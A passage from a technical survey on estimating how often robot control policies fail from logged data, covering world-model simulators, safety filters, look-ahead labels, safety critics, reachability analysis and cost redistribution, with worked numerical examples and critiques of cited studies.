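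The task with a prediction gap allowed a direct comparison of predicted and real failures. The arm poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and visibly spilling more than five grains counted as a violation. The training data contained 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened, but they couldn't show whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and a policy trained to spill the rice. For over half of the movements that caused a spill, the model that used only colour images had predicted a failure probability below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one movement.

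A test that includes only spills can't establish that the second model is better calibrated, as Kim and colleagues describe it. If a predictor gives 100 movements a 15% risk each and 15 of them cause a spill, it is perfectly calibrated, even though every spill had a predicted probability below 20%. The trials do show that the colour model lacked the information to distinguish dangerous movements from harmless ones.

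Leaving a risk factor out of the predictor's inputs matters most when the target policy works under different conditions from those in the log. If half of the logged bottles are empty, a predictor that can't tell full from empty should predict about half the risk of a full one. This is correct on average for the log. If the robot then handles only full bottles, the predicted hazard is about half the true hazard at every pour.

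Kim and colleagues also trained the wax model with thermal images and then ran it with colour images alone. The thermal images are meant to train the encoder to keep faint visual signs of heat, such as partly melted wax. The researchers report that their remedies made the robot safer but more cautious.

### How much caution a poor latent state forces

A safety filter can make up for a poor latent state by refusing every action that might be dangerous, but it then also refuses many safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose using logged steps to measure how often a filter refuses safe actions. They count a step as unsafe if a backup policy could no longer prevent a failure after it.

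If the encoder gives two situations the same latent state, anything computed from that state and a given action is also the same for both. This includes the outputs of failure classifiers and of monitors that try to detect when the dynamics model is unreliable. If one situation is safe and the other isn't, a safety filter that relies on them must be wrong about one of the two. A second encoder can recover a detail that the first one dropped, such as a small obstacle in the image, but not information the image doesn't contain, such as the temperature of a pan.

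Two real steps almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe steps and $b_j$ unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of safe steps that are in a cell with at least one unsafe step:

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Take an invented log with three cells:

| Cell | Safe steps | Unsafe steps |
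|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking | 600 | 0 |
| Fast turns | 300 | 10 |
| Deep leans | 100 | 40 |

The overlap is 400/1,000, or 40%. Mootz and colleagues prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe steps to refuse every unsafe step in the data. The filter has to refuse every cell that contains an unsafe step, including the safe steps in that cell. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum. Refusing only deep leans would cut the refusals to 10% but accept 10 of the 50 unsafe steps.

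The overlap depends heavily on cell size, ranging from 100% with a single cell to zero with one step per cell. It is therefore useful only for comparing encoders at the same resolution. A trained classifier can also do better than the minimum, because it can separate steps within a cell. A cell counts as clean until the log contains an unsafe step in it, so a log with few failures makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

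Mixed cells also distort estimates of the failure rate. A predictor that can't distinguish safe deep leans from unsafe ones gives every step in the deep-lean cell a failure risk of 40/140, or 29%, even if the target policy reaches only the unsafe ones.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a navigation task, where a ball has to get past a block that is visible only in the camera image. The first trains a classifier on top of a finished world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training, as SafeDreamer does with costs. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and with the same limit on accepted failures, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the ball reach the most goals. This is encouraging for anyone with plenty of labeled failures, but an encoder that learns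 only from 200 falls could easily memorise them.

### From a probability to an ending

Even a model that predicts the hazard perfectly can lose failures at the last stage, when a rule decides whether to end the rollout. The simplest rule ends it when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. This makes the fewest mistakes on a single step, because an event with a probability below 50% usually doesn't happen, but over a whole episode it can remove every failure. With a constant hazard of 0.001, the rule never ends a rollout, so the predicted chance of a fall is zero instead of 39%. The predicted chance is also zero for a policy that stumbles once per episode at a hazard of 30%, but it is 100% for a policy that has one deep wobble per episode at a hazard of 80%.

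Changing the threshold only produces different errors. A threshold of 0.2 gives the policy with the 30% stumble a predicted fall rate of 100%, and a threshold of 0.0005 ends every episode of the steady policy on its first step.

Drawing a random number avoids this. Gao and colleagues' simulator draws a stop signal $d_t$ at each step from a Bernoulli distribution, which is 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise:

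$$d_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}\Big(\sum_b w_b\,\mu_b(z_t^{b})\Big)$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the termination probability computed from branch $b$'s latent state $z_t^b$, and $w_b$ is the branch's weight. Averaging probabilities is harmless, unlike averaging torso heights. If two equally weighted branches give 90% and 10%, the average is 50%, which is also the overall chance of termination when we choose a branch at random and use its probability.

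A simpler version of Gao and colleagues' model, without branches, tended to overestimate the total reward of most policies on one Hopper dataset and one Walker2d dataset. The full model had the same problem on Walker2d, but less severely. Gao and colleagues suspect the cause is that their method can't represent lopsided distributions well. Missed terminations could also cause overestimates, because both robots can fall, and a simulated robot that should have fallen keeps collecting reward. Comparing only total rewards can't show which explanation is right.

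Instead of drawing a stop, the simulator can run every rollout to the step limit and give later steps less weight. The weight $w_t$ of a step is the probability that the robot is still upright when the step begins:

$$w_1 = 1, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t\,(1-p_t), \qquad \text{expected cost} = \sum_{t} w_t\,c_t$$

With a hazard of 0.001 per step, the weight drops to 0.61 by step 500, so a cost of 1 per step adds up to 394 instead of 500. Calculating the probability of a fall as 1 minus the final weight avoids the noise of stopping episodes at random.

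Both methods require care about which state the predictor takes as input. Suppose it uses the state and action before the fall and assigns an 80% risk to a deep wobble, and the dynamics model separately generates a fallen robot 80% of the time. If the two draws are independent, 16% of rollouts continue with the robot lying on the floor, a state for which the log has no data. With weights, the same rollouts can accumulate hundreds of steps of meaningless cost. To avoid this, the predictor can use the newly generated state, so that a fallen robot ends the rollout, or it can use the earlier state and action with a dynamics model trained only on steps after which the episode continued. Gao and colleagues' design is close to the first option, since each branch generates its predicted state and termination probability from the same latent state.

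Some safety filters score a planned sequence of actions by the highest failure probability at any step, as Kim and colleagues did over 16 steps. This value is a lower limit on the chance of at least one failure, and it can be far too low. If each of the 16 steps has an independent 10% chance of failure, the highest value is 10%, but the chance of at least one failure is 81%. The two numbers are closer if the uncertainty comes from a single unknown fact, such as whether a bottle is full.

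### Finding the stage that loses the falls

When the predicted fall rate is too low, replacing simulated parts with real ones can show which part of the simulator is at fault. For the walking robot, we can take every held-out step at which the lean first passes 15 degrees and follow the real robot for 20 steps. We can then start the simulator from the same states with the same logged actions.

Suppose 8% of the real robots fall within those 20 steps. In the simulator, the torso drops below 40 centimetres in only 2% of the rollouts. The learned predictor gives the generated states a 1% chance of a fall, and a 0.5 threshold ends no rollouts. The dynamics model therefore loses three-quarters of the falls, the predictor loses half of the remainder, and the threshold removes the rest. Training the predictor on more falls could at best raise the estimate to 2%, unless it also learned to recognise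 the distorted states in which a real robot would have fallen.

If the simulated heights are right but the predictor's probabilities are too low, the next check is to give the predictor the real states from the same 20 steps. If it does well on those but poorly on the generated states, that suggests the problem Talvitie described. Poor predictions on both suggest that the training data is at fault or that the states lack a sign of danger, and a classifier trained on the raw sensor readings can help tell these apart.

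The starting points have to depend only on information available at the time. Starting 20 steps before each recorded fall would make the real fall rate 100% by construction. Because some robots in the same position recover, even a perfect simulator would produce fewer falls than that and would appear to be losing them.

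## Predicting eventual failure from the current state

A model that simulates a 500-step walk can miss a fall at any step. Another approach skips the simulation and learns to predict later failure directly from the log. The predictor takes the robot's current state, and sometimes its next action, and returns one number that covers the whole period up to some future point. The meaning of that number depends on the training target, and several popular targets don't give a probability.

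### Labels that look ahead

The simplest method changes the labels. Instead of marking only the step where the robot falls, we mark every step that has a fall within the next $H$ steps:

$$y_t^{(H)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a failure follows within } H \text{ steps} \\ 0 & \text{if the next } H \text{ steps are all safe} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if the record stops before either is certain} \end{cases}$$

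With $H = 50$, the robot's 200 positive steps become about 10,000, or 1% of the log. A classifier trained on these labels with the usual cross-entropy estimates the chance of a fall within 50 steps. A random batch of 256 steps now contains two or three positives on average, so training is faster. The classifier can also learn signs that appear well before the fall, such as a lean that grows with each stride. But the 10,000 positives come from only 200 independent failures. As before, we have to keep each episode whole when we split the log into training and test data.

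The last 50 steps of each timeout have unknown labels because the robot might have fallen just after the record stopped, which is another case of censoring. These 90,000 steps make up over 9% of the log. Marking them all as safe makes the estimated risk too low. Leaving out only these steps means that every remaining step after 450 comes from an episode with a fall. If the inputs include the step number or the battery level, the classifier then learns that a late step always means a fall. Leaving out steps 451 to 500 of every episode, including those that ended in a fall, avoids both errors.

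A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but noisier labels, because more can happen between the state and the outcome. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, compared horizons on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a predictor on flat ground and used it to adjust the robot's actions, then tested the robot with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise between staying upright and collecting reward. With 50 steps the predictor was harder to train and often too cautious, and performance tended to drop. The experiment tested the whole controller, so the best horizon for estimating a fall rate could be different.

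Ju and colleagues also weight an unsafe step by $\gamma_{\text{label}}^{\,n}$ when the failure comes $n$ steps later, because they consider labels more reliable when the failure is close. This makes the predicted probability of failure too low. Every fall within the horizon should count in full towards that probability, even though a fall 40 steps later is weaker evidence that the current state was dangerous. Suppose 20% of a group of similar steps lead to a fall, always 40 steps later. With $\gamma_{\text{label}} = 0.95$, the weighting shrinks the odds by a factor of about 8, and the predicted risk is 3% instead of 20%.

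Ju and colleagues also mix safe and unsafe steps in a fixed ratio in each training batch, which has the opposite effect and raises the predicted risk. Making half of each batch unsafe would multiply the odds of a fall in the robot's log by about 94, so the 3% would become 75%. If the falls came on the next step, the same 20% risk would become 96%. They then average only the most pessimistic of several predictors. These choices may suit a controller that has to react to imminent danger, but the output is not the probability of a fall within $H$ steps.

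### Labelling whole episodes

The horizon can also be the whole episode. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that gives a warning during an episode that is likely to end in a violation. Its inputs are the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. The monitor groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the agent has visited so far. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then uses this record to estimate the probability of a violation.

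Their training sets had about as few failures as the robot's log: 215 unsafe episodes out of 2,200 for balancing a pole on a cart, 279 out of 2,200 for driving a car up a hill, and 222 out of 4,000 for motorway driving. In 1,000 new episodes of each task, the monitor predicted 99 of 99 violations with the pole, 132 of 132 on the hill and 40 of 59 on the motorway. Even for the pole, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

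In the pole task, the alarm came early, at step 41 on average, about 104 steps before failure. In the motorway task, it came only about three steps before failure. There were also false alarms in 46 of the 941 safe motorway episodes, compared with 11 false alarms in the pole task and two in the hill task. The motorway agent could observe other cars only within a certain range, so some collisions may have depended on cars it couldn't observe. Counting how often the agent visited each group of states, instead of recording only whether it did, improved the later predictions.

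These results are good for so few failures, but they show that the forest can give useful warnings, not that its probabilities are calibrated. The forest was trained on complete episodes and then applied to partial ones, so an early output of 30% may not mean that 30% of such episodes end badly. The alarm used the upper end of a "confidence interval" based on disagreement between the trees. That interval shrinks as trees are added to the forest, even if the log contains no new failures.

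The same agent produced both the training and test episodes. Labels based on later outcomes depend on what the behaviour policy did next, so they don't show what a different policy would have done. If the behaviour policy always recovers after a stumble, every stumble is labelled safe, and a target policy that recovers less often gets the same low estimate of failure risk.

### Passing the risk backwards

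A safety critic can estimate the risk of the target policy instead. It learns by bootstrapping from its own estimate for the next state, so it needs only one logged step at a time. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, both use this recursion:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

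Here $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ violates the constraint. The factor $(1-c_t)$ stops the sum at the first violation, so each episode can fail only once. The expectation is over the possible next states and the actions the policy under evaluation would take in them. Training reduces the squared difference between the equation's two sides.

Take a short chain in which a lean always leads to a stumble, then a deep wobble, then a fall. All estimates start at zero, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If each pass updates every state from the previous pass's values, the label moves back by one state at a time:

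| Pass | Lean | Stumble | Deep wobble | Fallen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |

If the robot falls after only 80% of its deep wobbles and stays safe after the rest, the final values are 0.78, 0.78 and 0.79. The critic can learn these values only if the log includes the fallen state. If software overwrites the last state of each episode, the critic learns only zeros.

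Timeouts cause less trouble here than with horizon labels, because bootstrapping leaves no step with an unknown label.

The critic can also share evidence between episodes. Suppose ten episodes reach a deep wobble after a sharp turn, 90 others reach the same wobble in other ways, and half of all 100 end in a fall. Horizon labels estimate the risk of the sharp turn from its ten outcomes, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The critic learns the risk of the wobble from all 100 outcomes and passes it back to the turn, with a standard error of about 5 points. This works only if the wobble is equally dangerous however the robot got there. If the sharp turn also leaves a foot badly placed and the state doesn't include foot position, the critic's estimate for the turn will be biased. The horizon labels avoid this bias, although they are still noisy.

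### What the discount does to the number

The discount factor $\gamma$ controls how far back the failure signal travels. As with the discounted costs earlier, it also means that $Q$ isn't the probability of a fall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a certain failure 100 steps ahead scores $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. A 37% chance of falling right now has the same score. For the walking robot with its constant hazard of 0.00021, the critic would converge to

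$$Q = \frac{0.00021}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99979} \approx 0.02$$

although the chance of falling within 500 steps is 10%. The 0.02 does have a meaning. It is the chance of falling before an imaginary coin, with a 1% chance of ending the walk at each step, ends it first. This is seldom what anyone wants to know.

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 removes the discount, and Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that $Q$ is then the probability of ever violating the constraint. But a robot with a constant chance of falling at each step, however small, will eventually fall, so this probability is 100% for every state. Similarly, in their maps of the critic for simple navigation tasks, risk spread outwards from the obstacles as $\gamma$ increased, until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart.

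A better fix is to count down the remaining steps. Let $Q_k$ be the chance of failure within $k$ more steps, starting from $Q_0 = c$:

$$Q_k(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

This is a true probability with no discount. The critic needs $k$ as an extra input, and an error in $Q_{10}$ can carry over to $Q_{11}$ and all later estimates.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, start from the same recursion, written for survival instead of failure, and look for what stays constant as the horizon grows. They criticise discounting for weakening the link to the true safety probability. Under conditions that usually hold when a robot can get from any safe state to any other, the chance $Z(t,s)$ of surviving $t$ steps from state $s$ settles into a simple form:

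$$Z(t,s) \approx k\,\phi(s)\,\lambda^t$$

The number $\lambda$ is the share of survival probability that remains after each further step, and is the same for every starting state. The function $\phi$ compares the chances of survival from different states, and $k$ is a constant. For the robot, $\lambda$ is 0.99979, since $0.99979^{500}$ is 90%. If an ordinary stride has $\phi = 1$ and the robot falls from 80% of deep wobbles, a deep wobble has $\phi = 0.2$. The robot's chance of surviving another 500 steps from a deep wobble is then $0.2 \times 90\%$, or 18%.

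To learn these quantities from a log, Jang and colleagues use a version of $\phi$ that also depends on the action, $\psi(s,a)$, and minimise

$$\left(\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}\text{ safe}]\,\psi(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \lambda\,\psi(s_t,a_t)\right)^2$$

averaged over the logged steps that start in a safe state. An extra term keeps the largest value of $\psi$ at 1, because a $\psi$ of zero everywhere would otherwise fit perfectly. This fixes the scale arbitrarily, so turning $\psi$ into a survival probability requires estimating the constant as well. The result is also very sensitive to $\lambda$. An estimate of 0.9999 instead of 0.99979 would halve the robot's predicted fall rate, to 5%.

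Their test on a real robot arm relied on the ranking. The arm had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling or hitting anything. They trained $\psi$ on 150 successful and 203 failed demonstrations, then sampled 50 actions at each step from a policy that imitated the demonstrations. In sets of 20 trials, taking the tenth-safest action worked best, and beat a policy trained only on the successes. In one failed run without the filter, $\psi$ dropped when the arm gripped the bowl badly, before any almonds spilled. This shows that $\psi$ can give early warning of failure when more than half of the demonstrations are failures, which is much easier than learning from the walking robot's log.

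Higher scores generally meant safer outcomes, except for the action with the highest score. Jang and colleagues attribute this exception to unfamiliar actions, whose scores were based on little data.

### Actions the log doesn't contain

Any critic for a new policy has the same problem. Suppose that at a deep lean the behaviour policy always takes a short step, while the target policy takes a long stride half the time. The recursion needs $Q(\text{deep lean}, \text{long stride})$, but the log has no example of that pair. The network returns a guess based on other states and actions, and the next update gives that guess half the weight in the value of the state before the lean. Further training spreads the guess to earlier states in the episode, and because the log is fixed, no new data corrects it.

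Using the logged next action avoids the guess, but the critic then predicts failure under the behaviour policy, as Jang and colleagues note about their own method, or under a mixture of policies if several produced the log. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that including data from a reckless early policy makes even a cautious action look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it in the log. They update their critic with new episodes from the current policy, which isn't possible with only a log.

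*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) allows this pessimism at first. Its critic learns from logs of simulated robots that differ in physical properties such as leg strength, then adapts to a new robot using a log 10 to 100 times smaller. Using failures from similar robots in this way cut violations by up to half. Because the logs consisted largely of violations, the critic initially overestimated the risk, and its estimates came down only as the new robot gathered experience.

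Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, make the overestimate deliberate. They add a term to the critic's loss that raises $Q$ for the actions the current policy would take and lowers it for the actions in the data:

$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[(Q(s,a)-\text{target})^2\right]$$

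To see how large the effect is, imagine a separate estimate for each state and action. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be how often the policy takes an action and $\beta(a|s)$ how often the log does. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose long strides make up 5% of the logged actions at a deep lean and 50% of the target policy's actions, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The critic then adds 0.45 to the estimated risk of a long stride and subtracts 0.02 from that of a short step. Averaged over the target policy's actions, the estimate rises by 0.21. The increase is the same whether the long stride is dangerous or safe. Because each estimate feeds into the one before it, the increases can add up along an episode.

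This caution can help when training a robot. On five simulated robot tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier methods. They also prove an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability, but it contains a term that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bound can easily exceed 1 unless each update changes the policy very little. It also relies on running the previous policy and counting its failures.

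Making the critic conservative worsens its calibration, which matters when estimating a fall rate. A target policy that resembles the behaviour policy gets almost no increase in its estimated rate, even if both are dangerous, while a safer but unusual policy can get an estimate that is far too high. Recalibrating on held-out steps can't properly correct this, because the increase is largest for actions that are rare in the log. A high score therefore means either "dangerous" or "unfamiliar", and we can't tell which from the score alone.

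### Could any policy still avoid the failure?

Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, avoids the question of what the target policy would do. It asks whether the best possible policy could still prevent a failure. Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, apply it to a simulated racing car that steers from camera images. They need a distance to failure, $l(s)$, such as the distance to the edge of the road, which is negative once the car has crossed it. The value of a state is the smallest distance the car will reach if it drives as safely as possible from then on:

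$$V(s) = \max_{\text{policies}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l(s_t)$$

For example, the cart from the section on labels moves towards a wall at 2 metres per second and needs 1 metre to stop. At 3 metres from the wall, it can stop with 2 metres to spare, so $V = 2$. At half a metre, it has half a metre too little room to stop, so $V = -0.5$. A negative value means that no policy can prevent the crash.

The learned version uses a recursion with a discount:

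$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\}$$

The minimum passes the worst distance back to earlier states, whereas the safety critic passes back an average. For continuous actions, Chen and colleagues train a second policy only to find the safest action, and use its choice in place of the maximum over actions. This second policy takes over whenever the value of the racing policy's proposed action falls below a safety margin.

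The reachability value is a distance, not a probability. A reckless driver who never brakes has a 100% chance of hitting the wall from 3 metres away, but the value there is still 2. A negative value does apply to every policy. If 8% of a target policy's walks enter states with a correctly estimated negative value, at least 8% will eventually end in a fall, even if the simulator fails to reproduce the falls. Random events make this harder. A hard enough push can topple a robot from any posture, so no state is safe unless the analysis limits the size of the push. Jang and colleagues object that reachability values are not tied to the actual chance of failure and can be too conservative.

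Discounting can also give the value the wrong sign. If a robot stays 1 metre clear of an obstacle for 100 steps and then ends up 1 metre past its edge whatever it does, the true value is −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the recursion gives $1 - 2 \times 0.99^{100}$, or 0.27, which looks safe. A safety margin above 0.27 would flag this state as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues compared their reachability update with the updates of Srinivasan and Bharadhwaj on two small control problems where the true safe set is known. With the same data, the reachability update was more accurate, and it learned from fewer samples. But the test measured how well each method identified the states that are safe under the best possible control, which is what the reachability update is designed to compute. It doesn't show which method best predicts the failure rate of a given policy. The reachability update also received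 a distance at every step, while a standard safety critic learns from a 0 or a 1.

That distance is the method's main advantage when the log contains few falls. The walking robot's torso height minus 40 centimetres can be computed at all 950,000 steps, so a near miss at 42 centimetres is informative even though it has the same 0 label as an ordinary stride. But taking the maximum over actions causes problems offline. If the network's estimates for ten untried actions are all uncertain, taking the maximum uses the most optimistic one, and a state from which the robot cannot recover may look safe.

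### Choosing a target

| Training target | Main sources of bias | Variance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon label | Describes the behaviour policy, with errors near timeouts if late steps are mishandled | High, because each state depends on the outcomes of the few episodes that visited it, and higher for long horizons | Failures, in episodes with their steps in order |
| Safety critic | Discounting, and guesses about actions missing from the log | Lower, because episodes that pass through the same state share their outcomes | Failures, and the target policy's actions in similar states; separate steps are enough |
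| Reachability value | Ignores what the target policy does, and can be too optimistic about untried actions | Often low, because every step has a measured distance | A distance to failure, and a variety of actions close to it; failures help less |

A critic can sometimes learn from few steps. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues' method still worked well after pretraining on 1,000 steps instead of 20,000. But they had collected those steps by steering the arm so that it was likely to topple the blocks. A random sample of 1,000 steps from the walking robot's log would have about an 80% chance of containing no falls.

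Horizon labels are the natural first choice when the target policy is a small change to the behaviour policy, because they are easy to check against held-out episodes. For a policy that acts differently, a critic that counts down the remaining steps estimates the right quantity, but its accuracy is limited by how well the log covers that policy's actions.

A critic can also take over from a simulator before the simulated states drift too far from the log, as Park and Lee did for rewards. With ten simulated steps under the target policy and a critic for the next $k$, the chance of a fall is

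$$P = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - Q_k(s_{11},a_{11})\right)\prod_{t=1}^{10}(1-h_t)\right]$$

where the average covers rollouts that use the survival weights described earlier instead of stopping at a predicted fall. The simulator then has ten chances to lose a fall instead of 500. If changing the switch from step 10 to step 20, while shortening $k$ by ten, changes the answer a lot, the simulator and the critic disagree about the risk, and at least one of them is wrong.

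## Learning when violations are labelled coarsely or not recorded

Horizon labels and safety critics both depend on a log that marks the step at which each failure happened, but many logs are less precise. A supervisor may have sorted whole episodes into good and bad ones, or pressed a stop button without noting which earlier action caused the problem. Other logs contain no violations because someone always intervened before one occurred. In both cases, programmers have to construct the missing labels. Constructed labels can help train a safer policy, but they often can't be used to estimate how frequently a policy will fail.

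### Dividing one label among many steps

The easiest way to get step labels is to copy an episode's label to all its steps. In the walking robot's log, this would mark all 50,000 steps of the 200 falling episodes as unsafe, including thousands of ordinary strides. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the chance that a step comes from an episode with a fall, which can be a useful warning. But if a simulator adds up these estimates as costs, it counts each fall about 250 times, and the average cost per logged episode is 25 instead of 0.1.

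Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, avoid this by dividing a single unit of cost among the steps. They start from stop-feedback, where a person or a monitoring program marks the first unsafe step and cuts off the rest of the episode. The episode's cost $C$ is 1 if this happened and 0 otherwise. They then train a sequence model, a network that reads the episode step by step, to predict $C$. If $\hat{C}_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, the cost of that step is the change in the prediction:

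$$\tilde{c}_t = \hat{C}_t - \hat{C}_{t-1} + \delta_t, \qquad \hat{C}_0 = 0$$

The correction $\delta_t$ is zero except at the last step $T$, where it is $C - \hat{C}_T$. With this correction, the step costs add up to exactly $C$ because the intermediate predictions cancel.

In an invented example, a robot takes two five-step walks that begin the same way. It falls in one and recovers from a stumble at step 3 in the other.

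| Step | Fall: prediction | Fall: cost | Recovery: prediction | Recovery: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 (stumble) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

The original label put the whole cost of the fall on step 5. Now half of that cost is on step 4, when the robot was still on its feet. The stumble now has a cost in both walks, and negative costs during the recovery then cancel it.

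This is useful for short rollouts. Until the final correction, the costs add up to the latest prediction, so a rollout that stops after step 4 of the falling walk has a total of 0.8, whereas the original labels would give it zero. However, the new costs are not hazards, so putting the five costs of the falling walk into the survival formula gives a 71% chance of a fall, even though they add up to 1. Cross-entropy also can't handle negative labels, so the cost predictor has to be trained with something like squared error.

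Two earlier methods also work with coarse labels. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses a person's judgements of episode segments and treats learning from them as a classification problem with noisy labels. *TraCeS* estimates how much each step contributed to a yes-or-no label for the whole episode. According to Gelo and colleagues, both need to collect more labels during training, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

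### What the total does and doesn't guarantee

The step costs add up to $C$ however bad the sequence model is. Gelo and colleagues present this as a strength. It prevents errors in the total for logged episodes, but it doesn't ensure that the costs are assigned to the right steps.

The training loss Gelo and colleagues describe compares only an episode's final prediction with its label. Suppose every safe episode runs to the step limit and every unsafe one stops earlier, as in the robot's log. A model that outputs 1 before the limit and 0 at the limit then fits the labels perfectly, but it assigns the whole cost to the first step of every episode and cancels it at the timeout. Comparing the prediction with the label at every step would rule this out, and with enough data, $\hat{C}_t$ would then approach the probability of a violation under the behaviour policy. Their model still seems to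 have learned sensible predictions, because in their motorway task the learned risk rises gradually as the car approaches traffic.

They also prove that the new costs leave the best policy unchanged. The proof uses undiscounted sums, but their definition of the constraint discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost 50 steps earlier multiplies its discounted value by 1.65, so a policy that met the limit under the original costs may exceed it under the new ones.

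A simulator has a further problem because each cost depends on what came before. In the earlier example, a deep wobble means an 80% chance of a fall. If the robot wobbles during normal walking, the prediction jumps from 0 to 0.8. If it stumbles first, the prediction may already be 0.7, so the wobble adds only 0.1. A cost predictor that uses only the current state would learn the average, 0.45 if both cases are equally common in the log. The total predicted cost up to and including the wobble would then be 0.45 without a stumble and 1.15 with one, when both should be 0.8. Running the sequence model on the simulated episode and reading off its latest prediction avoids this error.

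### Tests with stop-feedback

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives through motorway traffic and must stay more than 0.2 units from other vehicles. In the other, a seven-joint robot arm must reach a target without entering a spherical hazard zone. Each log had 5,000 episodes, collected with policies trained only for reward. The main motorway test mixed these in equal parts with random driving.

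They trained the same policy-learning algorithm on the redistributed costs, on the original stop labels and on the output of a classifier trained with focal loss. A fourth version ignored safety. For each method they tried five cost limits, trained three policies per limit and ran the policy with the fewest violations for 1,000 episodes. If they had to run the candidates to find that policy, someone with only a log couldn't choose a policy this way.

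They report that redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks, but they don't say which comparison this refers to. On the motorway task, the reward with redistribution wasn't significantly different from that of the policy trained without a safety limit ($p = 0.35$), but with five runs per method, the test could have detected only a large drop in reward.

The method was also less sensitive to bad labels. Gelo and colleagues moved the stop point of each unsafe episode by up to 15 steps in either direction in one test, and reversed the labels of a random 20% of episodes in another. Violations rose more sharply for the two methods trained on the original labels or the classifier than for this method. This makes sense for shifted stop points, because redistribution already spreads the cost over nearby steps.

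These results are about policies, and the logs contained plenty of violations, so the results don't show whether a sequence model trained on 200 falls could place the costs correctly. Gelo and colleagues point out that the method finds statistical associations rather than causes. If the robot always slows down before stairs and then falls on them, the method assigns part of the cost to slowing down.

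### Learning costs from comparisons

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, use labels that don't even mark where an episode became unsafe. Their method learns from 50 trajectories marked as non-preferred, all with high reward and high cost, and a larger unlabelled set with high reward and mixed costs. A cost model gives every step a number between 0 and 1. Training compares a five-step piece $N$ of a non-preferred trajectory with a piece $U$ of an unlabelled one, and maximises the predicted probability that $N$ costs more:

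$$P(N \text{ costs more than } U) = \frac{e^{C(N)}}{e^{C(N)} + e^{C(U)}}$$

Here $C$ is the discounted sum of the step costs. A second part of the loss trains the encoder to give similar representations to steps from the same trajectory.

The probability in this formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. Adding 0.1 to the cost of every step leaves the probability unchanged, but it adds 50 to the undiscounted cost of a 500-step walk. The model can therefore learn from the comparisons which steps are worse, but not the total cost.

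Burnwal and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with five random seeds each, and report that it outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8. They also compared the predicted and true total costs of the unlabelled trajectories:

| Task | Mean cost, non-preferred | Mean cost, unlabelled | Were the true totals recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 616 | 125 | Yes |
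| Ant, speed limit | 460 | 122 | Yes |
| Circling between boundaries | 248 | 130 | Yes |
| Pressing buttons | 169 | 85 | Partly |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 155 | 110 | Partly |
| Moving to goals | 84 | 39 | Partly |

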